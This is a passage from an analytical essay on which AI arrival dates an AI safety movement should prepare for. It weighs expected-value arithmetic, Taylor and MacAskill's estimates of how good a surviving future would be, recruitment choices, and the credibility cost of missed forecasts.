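| Early arrival is 75% likely, and the effort adds 0.2 points there | 0.15 | 0.125 |

If only the probability changes, early arrival has to be more than 83% likely before planning for it is the better choice. If only the early gain changes, it has to exceed about 0.33 points. If both change, smaller changes are enough, as in the last row, and few people could be confident that their own estimates are accurate to within those amounts.

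The first row could describe a student, and the third an experienced policy adviser who can start immediately. Even if they agree about when AI will arrive, they may be right to prepare for different dates. Delaney similarly thinks that people already in AI companies and key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. But according to *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, many newcomers come to believe that AI is close and probably fatal, then drop everything for research that might pay off in the next few years, even though they may lack the skills to add much in that time.

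The card player's rule is a special case of this test. If she doesn't draw End Hostilities, nothing she does changes the result, so Δ is zero in those games and she can ignore them. Likewise, planning only for the worlds you can still win is sound when nothing you do could make the worlds you drop better or worse.

### Why effort counts most in the middle

Nobody can observe Δ directly, so people often infer it from how hopeless a world seems. A standard way to do this is to assume that a year of effort raises the odds of success by the same proportion wherever they start. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 5% chance is odds of about 0.05. Under this assumption, plotting the chance of success against total effort gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

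Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the slope of this curve:

Δ ≈ *α* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance of success before the effort, and *α* is how much the effort changes the logarithm of the odds. If the effort raises the odds by about 2%, *α* is 0.02.

| Chance of success before the effort | Points added |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
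| 80% | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.1 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

One improvement rarely decides the outcome when the chance of success is 1%, because so much else has to go right, or when it is 99%, because things would nearly always have gone well anyway. Yudkowsky therefore measures progress in odds, so a project that doubles them counts as real progress even where the percentage hardly moves. Odds work well for comparing projects in the same world, but they can mislead someone choosing between worlds, because doubling the odds adds about 17 percentage points to a 50% chance and only 1 point to a 1% chance.

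The gains of 0.1 and 0.5 in the earlier example are consistent with a 5% chance of success in the early world and a 50% chance in the later one. They are equally consistent with a 95% chance of success in the early world. The next table keeps the early world at 60% likely and shows why it isn't enough to know where most of the good outcomes are.

| Chance of success, early | Chance of success, later | Share of good outcomes that come late | Value of effort, early | Value of effort, later |
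|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 87% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 50% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 95% | 56% | 0.30 | 0.04 |

In the second row, most good outcomes come early, but effort is better spent on the later world. In the third row, the reverse is true. Someone who prepares for long timelines because they expect most survivors to have had them is right in the first row but wrong in the third.

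With these odds of arrival and a 50% chance of success in the later world, the next year of effort should go to the early world if its chance of success is between about 21% and 79%. Writing it off as too hard is therefore justified only if that chance is below about 21%.

### When "fifty-fifty" means "already decided"

A 50% chance can mean two different things. In Forethought's example, a bill is before a city council. If the members are undecided, a campaigner may well change the result. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already made up his mind, she can do little, but she still gives the bill even odds as long as she doesn't know what he decided.

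Forethought shows that the expected gain shrinks as this kind of uncertainty grows:

expected Δ ≈ *α* × (*p̄* × (1 − *p̄*) − variance)

where *p̄* is the average of the chances she considers possible, and the variance measures how far apart they are. Suppose the later world's 50% really means that its chance of success is either 5% or 95%, and she can't tell which. The variance is then about 0.20, and the gain from a year of effort falls from 0.5 points to 0.1. In the original example, the later world is now worth 0.04 and the early one 0.06, so the answer flips.

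This is a serious problem for people who build for later worlds because those worlds look more hopeful. Much of that hope rests on governments or companies behaving differently by then, which may or may not happen regardless of what the movement does. Forethought itself applied the argument to the chance that humanity, having survived, reaches a mostly great future. Allowing for the uncertainty cut the estimated gain by about 60%, though that figure depends on its researcher's best guess at the distribution.

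These comparisons also assume that a year of effort moves the odds by the same proportion in both worlds. Forethought warns that *α* varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. One reason to expect a larger *α* in the early world is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by the deadline. In the first example, effort in the early world is as valuable as effort in the later one if it moves the odds about three and a half times as far, which is well within the range of effort ratios that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed. So a chance of success as low as 5% isn't enough reason on its own to give up on early arrival.

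### Where the reasoning goes wrong

The easiest mistake to miss is adding assumptions one at a time, which Yudkowsky described. An organiser might assume that AI won't arrive before 2040, that governments will have agreed on limits by then, and that her recruits will still be in the field. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, all three hold in only 2.7% of worlds. A project that helps only in those worlds must do about 37 times as much good there to match one that helps in every world. Assumptions can make one another more likely, since limits on AI would delay its arrival. If the second and third each had a 60% chance given the ones before, all three would hold in about 11% of worlds. Either way, she has to write down the assumptions and multiply their probabilities, which people who reason this way usually don't do.

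A plan to avoid extinction probably needs several things to go right, and Ladish thinks it is reasonable for someone to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. This is sound because she is trying to make one condition true without assuming that the others already are. The value of her work still depends on the chance that the others hold. If there are two others with a 30% chance each, raising the chance of the one she works on by one percentage point raises the plan's chance of success by 0.09 points.

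People also tend to find outs that suit them. A teacher may decide that there is time to train a generation of students, while a lobbyist may decide that everything depends on the next vote in Congress. Personal skill is a good reason to expect a larger effect in one world than in another, so it belongs in Δ, but it doesn't affect when AI will arrive. If someone's estimate of P changes when she considers a different career, she has probably adjusted her forecast to suit the career.

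Planning only for winnable worlds can also harm the worlds a planner ignores. Suppose a project would add 0.5 points in the later world but subtract 0.4 points in the early one, because it takes experienced researchers away from urgent work. With the original probabilities it is worth 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, so the movement would be better off without it. A planner who ignored the early world would count only the 0.20 gain. One commenter on Ladish's post thought such damage was especially bad when different people commit to different plans. Another pointed out that in a card game the worst win is better than any loss, but in real life a drastic step that might be worth taking for a 2% better chance of survival might not be worth it for 0.02%.

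The most serious objection in that discussion was that nobody can work out all the outs for AI, as card players often can in a game. A plan that bets everything on one known out may ruin others that the planner never noticed. When players can't see their outs, Wizards of the Coast advises them to complicate the game and hope that something turns up, which is poor advice for a movement. Another commenter argued that it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people with reckless plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, which is only partly reassuring. He also admitted that he didn't know of any outs, and was working on things that an out might require. Movement-building can suit this situation because skilled people and trusted organisations would be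 useful for many outs, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, though it is less suitable when organisers train everybody for a single plan.

Finally, this reasoning can produce a bad result for a group even when each member applies it correctly. A hundred people who accept the figures in the first example would all choose the later world, because 0.20 is more than 0.06. But those figures are for the next year of effort, and each additional person who plans for the later world adds less. *Sentient welfare across three futures* argues that individuals often do best to specialise, but that a community shouldn't bet everything on one future. A critic of Ladish's slogan raised another problem, that people who each choose a different out will often work at cross-purposes without shared leadership. A group that helps a careful company win the race to build AI and a group that tries to stop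 the race may both be playing to real outs, but each makes the other's out less likely.

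## Does the answer depend on what the movement is trying to achieve?

The comparisons so far have treated a percentage point of survival as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. That is right only if the futures after survival are equally good, and they may not be. For example, humanity could keep control of AI and still end up under a permanent dictatorship. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill asked how the value of surviving varies with when AI arrives. They concluded that the best date to prepare for depends on what someone is trying to achieve and what they have to offer.

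### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two kinds of impact. Takeover impact comes from lowering the chance that AI seizes control from humanity. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup.

Each kind is worth more when the other problem goes well. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a tyrant then rules for ever, and a plan for governing the future fairly is useless if AI takes over first. A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, gives a formula that in words reads:

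gain = (rise in the chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future) + (new chance of avoiding takeover × rise in the value of the future)

Value runs from 0, the future after an AI takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, and a future without takeover would be worth 0.20. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 in expected value. Raising the value of a future without takeover from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. If that future were worth 0.40 instead of 0.20, the cut in takeover risk would add twice as much.

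Someone who works to prevent takeover needs to know when she could reduce the risk most and when survivors would have the best future. Someone who works on the quality of the future needs to know when people are most likely to survive. Taylor and MacAskill simplify by assuming that each project has only one kind of impact, though they accept that many have both.

### Why the date changes the future

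They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045) and expect a slower takeoff at the later dates.

A slower takeoff gives institutions earlier warning of each problem. It may also give them time to use human-controlled AI workers of about human ability to find solutions. Taylor and MacAskill think this helps most with dangers that nearly everybody would want to avoid if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and wars. It helps less with gradual changes in what people value, which many might not recognise as a danger.

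In later scenarios, science and philosophy also have eight to eighteen more years to progress, and governments have become used to working with AI. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor and MacAskill expect no binding international agreement on transformative AI and no major American government spending on safety research. But if AI spreads widely before transformative AI arrives, it could spread misinformation and help more people make biological weapons. They only weakly expect the benefits to outweigh these risks.

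But a longer wait means more years in which a great-power war or an engineered pandemic could happen before anyone has the technology to prevent it. It also gives China more time to catch up. Taylor and MacAskill expect later progress to depend more on producing chips, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. They think a Chinese victory would be much more likely to leave a handful of people in charge of the world.

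Taylor's estimates show how these forces work against each other. For the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist it, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States has the advantage, and the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China has it. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes.

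By 2045 her estimate of the chance of an American advantage falls to 35%, with a coup risk of 7%, while her estimate for China rises to 50%. The total risk is 0.35 × 0.07 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.27. This has hardly changed, but nearly all of it now comes from China, where Western campaigners have little influence.

### What survivors could expect

To value each scenario, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost everything worth having lies in futures close to the best achievable one. Reaching such a future after humanity has avoided an AI takeover requires four more things. First, no group of fewer than 20 people can end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. Second, no other catastrophe can derail civilisation. Third, enough people with good values must have some power. Fourth, those people must not commit to their views too early, lose good ideas to propaganda or fail to strike deals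 with people who want something else. Each probability in the table assumes success in the rows above it.

| Chance of success | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
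| Good enough values have some power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Their figure for the future's value | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The last row should be the product of the four rows above it. For Taylor's 2035 column, 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27, as she reports. They set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if all this goes well, to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it would vary.

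Taylor's 2045 column has an error in either an input or the total. Her four probabilities multiply to 0.157, but the table gives 0.14. Her reasoning also implies a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, not 75%, and with that figure the product is 0.15. Correcting this doesn't change the order of the dates, with 2035 best, then 2027, then 2045. But it makes her 2035 future worth about 1.75 times her 2045 future, instead of the 1.93 times she reports. MacAskill's 2045 probabilities give 0.042 instead of 0.043, which is probably due to rounding.

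MacAskill's estimates are about a quarter of Taylor's, mainly because he thinks few people have values good enough to lead to a near-best future. They rank the dates in the same order, but for different reasons. Taylor's estimate falls after 2035 mostly because she worries more about AI-driven propaganda wars in the later scenario. MacAskill barely lowers his number in that row and instead expects fewer people with good values to hold power, partly because of China. Both rows are weak support for a ranking, since Taylor calls her numbers in each "illegible guesses" and MacAskill feels especially unsure about the reflection row.

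### How much more risk the early worker must remove

For a researcher trying to prevent a takeover, the choice between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios depends on a ratio, which is 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 on Taylor's figures and 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 on MacAskill's. If she could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she should prefer the 2027 scenario only if she could cut it there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. She should prefer 2045 to 2035 only if she could remove about 58% more risk there on MacAskill's figures, or 75% more on Taylor's corrected ones.

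These thresholds treat the two dates as equally likely, because Taylor and MacAskill set aside the question of when AI will arrive. A researcher who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 has to double the ratios, so she should choose the 2027 scenario only if she could remove about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk there as in the 2035 one. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely, she should choose it even if she could remove somewhat less risk there.

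A factor of 1.3 or 1.5 is small compared with the other uncertainties. When Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues how much more work the later scenario would receive than the early one, their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. The value of the future will rarely determine which timeline to prioritize for someone who has a strong reason to expect more influence at one date.

Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in the ranking either. They first expected later futures to be better, because early ones seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds partly because they had underrated the chance of a Chinese lead. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily make the 2027 future look best. Raising Taylor's reflection estimate for 2027 from 50% to 65% would make the 2027 future equal to the 2035 one. They think their main contribution is the idea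 that people should multiply by the value of the future at all.

Their table may also make the early scenario look better than it should. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example with two equally likely kinds of world. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe, and its future is worth 19% of the best possible. A badly run world has a 38% risk, and its future is worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world she saved is badly run, so the expected value of its future is only 1.9%.

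Taylor's estimates cover surviving societies in general. She raises her estimate for the early scenario on the grounds that a society that survived a fast takeoff must have been fairly competent. That increase should be smaller for a society that survived only because of one researcher's work, so the true threshold for preferring 2027 is probably higher than 1.29, though nobody has estimated by how much.

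### Why workers and donors should choose differently

The threshold helps explain why Taylor and MacAskill give workers and donors different dates to prepare for. They find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately could remove enough extra risk to justify preparing for 2027, when the movement would be short of skilled people rather than money.

If AI research is automated in 2035 instead, donors will have had time to build organisations, and the slower takeoff may give them a long period to pay AI systems to do safety research. An employer who wants a hundred more human researchers has to find them, and the hundredth will probably be worse than the first. With AI workers, she can run more copies of the best one. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise donors who want to prevent a takeover to focus on dates closer to 2035, although governments will probably be spending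 more on the problem by then.

This advice has quickly become dated for short timelines. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the advice was published and is now little more than one year away. For a policy specialist who needs six months to change jobs, the move would have taken a quarter of the remaining time in January 2026 and would take about half of it now.

### When the aim is a better future

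Trajectory work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives later, but they don't estimate how much more likely. In Delaney's example, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late, so the chance of avoiding it is 60% or 95%. If we treat that catastrophe as a takeover, the same improvement in the future's quality would be worth about 1.6 times as much in the late scenario. With his more pessimistic risks of 90% and 80%, it would be worth twice as much.

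Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether people could improve the future more on short timelines or long ones. By 2045 researchers should understand the problems better, and some dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, have received thorough public analysis only in the last few years. But many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or know people who do, and those companies may listen to unusual concerns, such as whether digital minds can suffer, that a government project in 2045 might ignore. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell which effect is larger, so they rely on the higher chance of survival on long timelines and tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future prepare for AI arriving around 2045.

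That recommendation doesn't suit every kind of trajectory work. On Taylor's own numbers, the risk of a coup in a dominant United States is about 19 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and about 2.5 in the 2045 one. Someone who knows how to make such a coup harder, such as a military lawyer or a security engineer at an AI company, therefore has nearly eight times as much risk to work on in the early scenario. Even with Delaney's risks, the greater chance of survival in 2045 offsets only a small part of that difference. The advice to wait for 2045 suits work on the rights of digital beings or the ownership of other solar systems better, because people may not need answers to those questions so soon.

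### How much effort should go to the quality of the future?

The date a whole movement should prepare for depends on how it divides its effort between these aims. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues for putting much more effort into the quality of the future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and, if it does, the future would be worth 10% of the best possible. Removing every risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

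*The case for trying to make good futures better* puts improving the quality of the future ahead of reducing existential risk for the next unit of effort. MacAskill claims only that the two are of comparable priority, because he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve that quality. The figure of 36 compares the sizes of the two problems and doesn't show how far a year of work would go towards solving either. A technical researcher can work on alignment without anyone's permission, while rules for space or for digital minds probably require many governments to agree. AI safety and AI governance took years to become established fields, and Forethought acknowledges that newer areas may not have that long. It considers work on the newer areas more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

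Of the objections to his focus on short timelines, Greenblatt had most sympathy for the argument that a large share of the work should go to improving the future, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. In his reply to Ord's essay, he disagreed with both parts but was very uncertain, and he didn't give his reasons. Taylor's coup estimates offer some support for his doubt about the second part. The first part matters more for movement-builders. If Greenblatt and MacAskill agreed completely about timelines, they could still want the movement to prepare for different dates, because they disagree about what most of its members should work on.

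Another commenter on Ord's essay complained that people who study problems other than alignment mostly assume they have plenty of time. He had seen almost no research reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon, and thought the best answer was to pause AI development. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, similarly argues that campaigning for an indefinite pause is a good idea whether AI is near or far.

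Unlike the two aims in Taylor and MacAskill's note, a pause would change when AI arrives. Their table doesn't show that delaying AI from 2027 to 2035 would make the future 29% to 54% better, because part of the 2035 scenario's advantage comes from slower takeoff. AI that arrives late has probably turned out to be hard to improve, whereas a pause would give governments time to prepare without making AI any harder to improve. Campaigners for a pause must also win before the systems they fear exist. They can ignore small changes in forecasts, but they can't leave the campaign until 2035.

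### What this means for recruitment

A movement that mainly wants to prevent a takeover in the next few years should recruit people who already have the skills it needs, such as security engineers, machine-learning researchers and officials with experience of technology policy. If it expects its best chance of preventing a takeover to come around 2035, it should also look for founders, managers and grant-makers who can spend large sums well, and train students who could work under them.

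A movement that wants to improve the future needs a broader mix of people. Lawyers, diplomats, political scientists and philosophers have more to offer on digital rights or the sharing of power than most engineers. Taylor and MacAskill also suggest building an AI safety community in China, because this would take a long time and China's attitude is more likely to matter later. They think supporting candidates for junior political offices is also more valuable on long timelines, because the candidates would have time to rise to more powerful ones.

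Recruiters should also consider who will join without their help. Using the American government's value of about $10 million for preventing one death, Forethought calculates that Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. As AI becomes visibly more dangerous, many people will want to work on preventing a takeover because they want to live, and the recent surge in applications to SPAR may be an early sign of this. Few people will feel the same urgency about who owns distant solar systems, so those who work on that question in 2040 are more likely to be there only because a recruiter persuaded them.

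## What is lost if effort is aimed at the wrong date?

A movement can choose a date that suits its aims and still be wrong about when AI arrives. If AI comes sooner than planned, the students will still be studying, the new organisations will still be hiring, and it will be too late to use those years differently. If it comes later, people will still have time to change course, but the movement may lack things that take ten years to build, such as officials in senior posts or a community of safety researchers in China.

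For a single piece of work, finishing too late is usually worse than finishing too early. A student who thinks an essay is due on Monday when it is due the following Friday loses a weekend, while one who thinks it is due on Friday when it is due that Monday fails the assignment. For a movement, the two mistakes are closer in harm, because hurrying also delays projects that need an early start.

### Two plans for a hundred people

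Suppose a movement of 100 people chooses between two plans for the next five years. Under the sprint plan, 90 people do direct work and 10 recruit. The building plan reverses those numbers. Each person-year of recruiting brings in half an additional person, and the recruits become useful in 2031, when everyone switches to direct work. Half of the direct work done before 2031 is still useful in 2041.

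| | Useful person-years if AI arrives in 2031 | Useful person-years if AI arrives in 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint plan | 450 | 1,475 |
| Building plan | 50 | 3,275 |

If returns are logarithmic, the loss from choosing the wrong plan can be measured in doublings of work. If AI arrives in 2031, the builders have done a ninth as much work as the sprinters, a loss of about 3.2 doublings. If it arrives in 2041, the sprinters are behind by about 1.2. Building when AI is close therefore loses nearly three times as much as sprinting when it isn't, so sprinting is the better of these two plans if the early date has more than about a 27% chance. Ord's one-in-five chance for the next five years is below that threshold, and Greenblatt's even odds are well above it.

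The threshold depends on how well recruitment works. If each recruiter brought in one additional person a year, it would be 35%. Transfer doesn't matter very much, because the work from the first five years is a modest part of the total by 2041. The threshold would be 30% if none of that early work were useful then, and 23% if all of it were.

### What each activity leaves behind

People who favour short timelines often add that work for an early date stays useful if AI comes late, while work for a late date is less useful if AI comes early. Greenblatt gave this as one of his reasons. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree in their Forethought note, since direct work for early scenarios builds a research community that could move on to other problems. The table gives a rough judgement for each main activity.

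| Activity | Aimed at an early date, but AI comes late | Aimed at a late date, but AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| General technical research | Researchers keep their skills, and some methods last | Unfinished theory, which AI systems might continue |
| Research suited only to today's systems | Mostly the researchers' experience | Rarely applies, since few people would do it for a late date |
| Domestic regulation | General laws stay in force, but rules written for today's models go out of date | Drafts and contacts that help a government act in a hurry |
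| Company relations | Little, if another company or a government leads | Little, if the contacts are at companies that don't yet lead |
| Student outreach | Graduates with some experience, who can train others | A few people in junior jobs |
| International institutions | An emergency agreement that governments could extend | Ideas for checking compliance, and some personal contacts |

If AI arrives later than expected, technical research keeps more of its value for a movement-builder than for the researcher who does it. Cook and Corlouer expected most of today's research on language models to no longer be useful by 2050, but a person who has learned to run careful experiments can run them on a different kind of system. Experienced recruits also remain useful. A security engineer who joins in 2027 because she expects AI in 2029 could be supervising newcomers in 2035, when the field will probably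 be short of mentors.

Regulation and company relations both give outsiders some control over developers, but regulation can last longer. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Companies still decide whom to admit, because states and the federal government haven't settled the rules for independent audits. If Anthropic is no longer a leading developer in 2036, that access will be of little use. A law requiring every large developer to admit auditors would apply to whichever company had replaced it.

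Close relations with a company can also do harm that outlasts the benefit. One co-author of METR's report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies and has tightened its rules since, but critics already question whether it can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Taylor and MacAskill expect advocates to have less access to a government project, even after years of building political connections. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that people who take long timelines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge today.

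Student outreach retains the least value of any movement-building work if advanced AI arrives early. A second-year undergraduate who has taken one AI safety course might help with events, communications or office work, but she can't fill the senior policy and research roles that would matter most in the last year or two before it arrives. Support work is useful, but few organisers would train a large cohort just to do it.

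Work on international institutions also has to start early, partly because people need time to think of solutions. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut the number of bombers that could reach each other's territory, and each needed proof that the other had done it. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the bombers in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, so that the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks ideas like that come to people who have worked on a problem for a long time, while many who now call an AI agreement unverifiable have thought about it for less than a day. A half-negotiated treaty restrains nobody, but a verification method that was already worked out could save weeks in an emergency.

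The claim about transfer holds fairly well for research skills, general laws and experienced recruits, but not for relations with particular companies or research on particular models. It also leaves out the main loss from sprinting, which is the long projects that nobody started.

### Can long projects wait?

Taylor and MacAskill warn that not all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred to the future". The loss from waiting can be estimated. A ten-year project, such as founding a research field, would be ready in 2036 if it started now and in 2041 if it started in 2031. The delay matters only if AI arrives between 2036 and 2041, because both versions would be too late before then and in time afterwards. On Ord's forecast, the chance of AI arriving in those five years is between 10% and 20%. The chance is lower on Kokotajlo's forecast, because he expects AI to arrive before 2036.

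That is a smaller loss than "it needs ten years, so start now" implies, but starting late also has a lasting effect, because fields and organisations keep growing after they are founded. One that grows by 10% a year and starts five years late will be 38% smaller at every later date than it would have been. A founder may be right to accept that if her alternative is urgent work that nobody else can do, but if it is ordinary work, she should start now.

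The other error, starting long projects that AI overtakes, may also do less harm than it seems. Vladimir_Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Alignment Forum, 2025) argues that future AI systems could finish research that people had barely begun. Once AI can do safety research, humans will have to tell it what to work on. Even a very incomplete line of research would give them a definite task to assign, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. His examples include agent foundations and decision theory, the mathematical study of what a rational agent is and how it should choose, which might otherwise take people decades. His argument doesn't depend on long timelines being at all likely.

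Charbel-Raphaël, who replied to the post, agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by "probably a factor of 10". If AI is months or a few years away, deep theory takes time away from testing existing systems or working on policy. A flawed theory could also steer AI researchers towards bad ideas. He suspected that theorists might like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

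His estimate lets us gauge how much the dispute matters. Suppose research that would take more than five years keeps a tenth of its value if AI arrives first, and all of it otherwise. On Ord's odds, the research keeps 82% of its naive value, compared with 80% if AI couldn't use it at all. On Greenblatt's odds, it keeps 55%, compared with 50%. For people with broad timelines, Vladimir_Nesov's argument therefore barely changes the decision unless AI can recover far more than a tenth. For someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive first, the argument nearly doubles the value of the research, from 10% to 19%, though most other options would probably still be better.

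The argument applies poorly to movement-building. An AI system may be able to continue a research agenda from written notes, but people can't hand over a student's unfinished training or the partial trust between two governments. Recruiting people who can set out a research problem clearly is the exception, because their notes could be useful within a year.

### When the named year passes

People who plan for an early date usually have to tell others about it, and they may lose credibility if AI doesn't arrive by then. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early scenarios grew large and gave the impression that AI was certainly coming soon, the field would look silly when nothing happened on schedule and would then find it harder to get attention for later dates. He thought people could guard against this, but Ord is more worried. Ord writes that forecasters may mean a year as a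 median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people have heard of *AI 2027* and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

The history of that scenario supports him. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began drafting the scenario in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025, when Lifland's was 2031. The group presented 2027 as an illustration and stressed their uncertainty several times. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030. Newspapers reported a retreat, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

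Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but several papers exaggerated the change by comparing the year he had once thought most likely with his new median. In his early 2026 forecast, the median was two years later than the most likely year, so this comparison can suggest a delay even when he hasn't changed his mind. Some articles also mistook the forecast on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, though it used Lifland's inputs. The group has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and put Kokotajlo's inputs on the website.

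Three months after those headlines, the forecasts began to move earlier again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reported this as the group pulling its forecast forward by five months, but Lifland's median for the automated researcher had moved by about three years.

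The same article left out the forecast's condition that developers don't deliberately slow down, which could hurt campaigners badly. If they win a pause in 2027 and the automated researcher doesn't appear, many people will remember the forecast as a false alarm, even though it wasn't wrong, and may conclude that the pause was unnecessary.

The dates could also pass without a pause. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, and Naam's comparison of real tasks with forecasts points the same way. Yet some of the latest warnings are very specific. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or bring down the government. Mother Jones reports that most people in this community still think such risks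 are more likely a few years away. If no such disaster has happened by next summer, critics may hold the six-month date against Christiano and overlook that he gave it only a "reasonable chance".

It is harder to say how much damage a missed date does. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both give their judgement and cite no measurements. Weather warnings offer a partial comparison, because forecasters issue enough of them for researchers to count the false alarms and see whether people still take shelter. But a storm warning usually comes from one official service, and people know within hours whether the storm came, whereas dates for AI come from forecasters who disagree, and the public tends to hear the most alarming ones. AI will probably also have had large effects by 2028, even if nobody has lost control of it. Someone whose job it has altered, or whose bank has suffered an AI cyberattack, may forgive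 a forecast that was three years out more readily than someone who boarded up their windows would forgive a false storm warning.

In the earlier example, if half the sprinters and their recruits left after 2031 because the movement had lost its reputation, the sprint would produce 850 useful person-years by 2041 instead of 1,475. The early date would then need a 38% chance, up from 27%, to justify the sprint. This is a reason for sprinters to state a range of dates in public, whatever date they plan for in private.

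Movement-builders can also lose credibility by saying AI will arrive later than it does. Most recent forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, and Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever AI company leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen. Officials may now be slower to listen to an organisation that told them in 2025 that they had plenty of time. If AI arrives early, that organisation will have no chance to regain their trust.

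### Arguing about dates

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks the argument over timelines takes up too much of the movement's attention. In her view, people have known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, and now they need to act on it. Forecasts, she argues, frighten newcomers without helping them to do anything, and let sceptics quibble over the exact year instead of facing the evidence. She thinks that if an organisation has to change its strategy with every new model, the strategy was too fragile to begin with.

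A commenter replied to Elmore that careful forecasts had persuaded people in government who would otherwise have worked on other problems, and that a specific scenario can motivate someone who vaguely feels that disaster is inevitable. The two differ mainly over whom the movement has to convince. Elmore wants to reach the public and thinks officials will follow, while the commenter thinks officials need a detailed case.

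Elmore's advice suits her own campaign because a pause would help on almost any date. It suits an organiser less well if she can fund only one salary and must choose between a school programme and a mid-career fellowship, since those produce results at different times. But even that organiser should rarely change her choice because timelines shift by six months. Mowshowitz offers a reasonable test in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A plan is bad if it relies on having time beyond 2027, or if it fails without a fallback if 2027 passes quietly.

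### What a wrong bet costs the person who makes it

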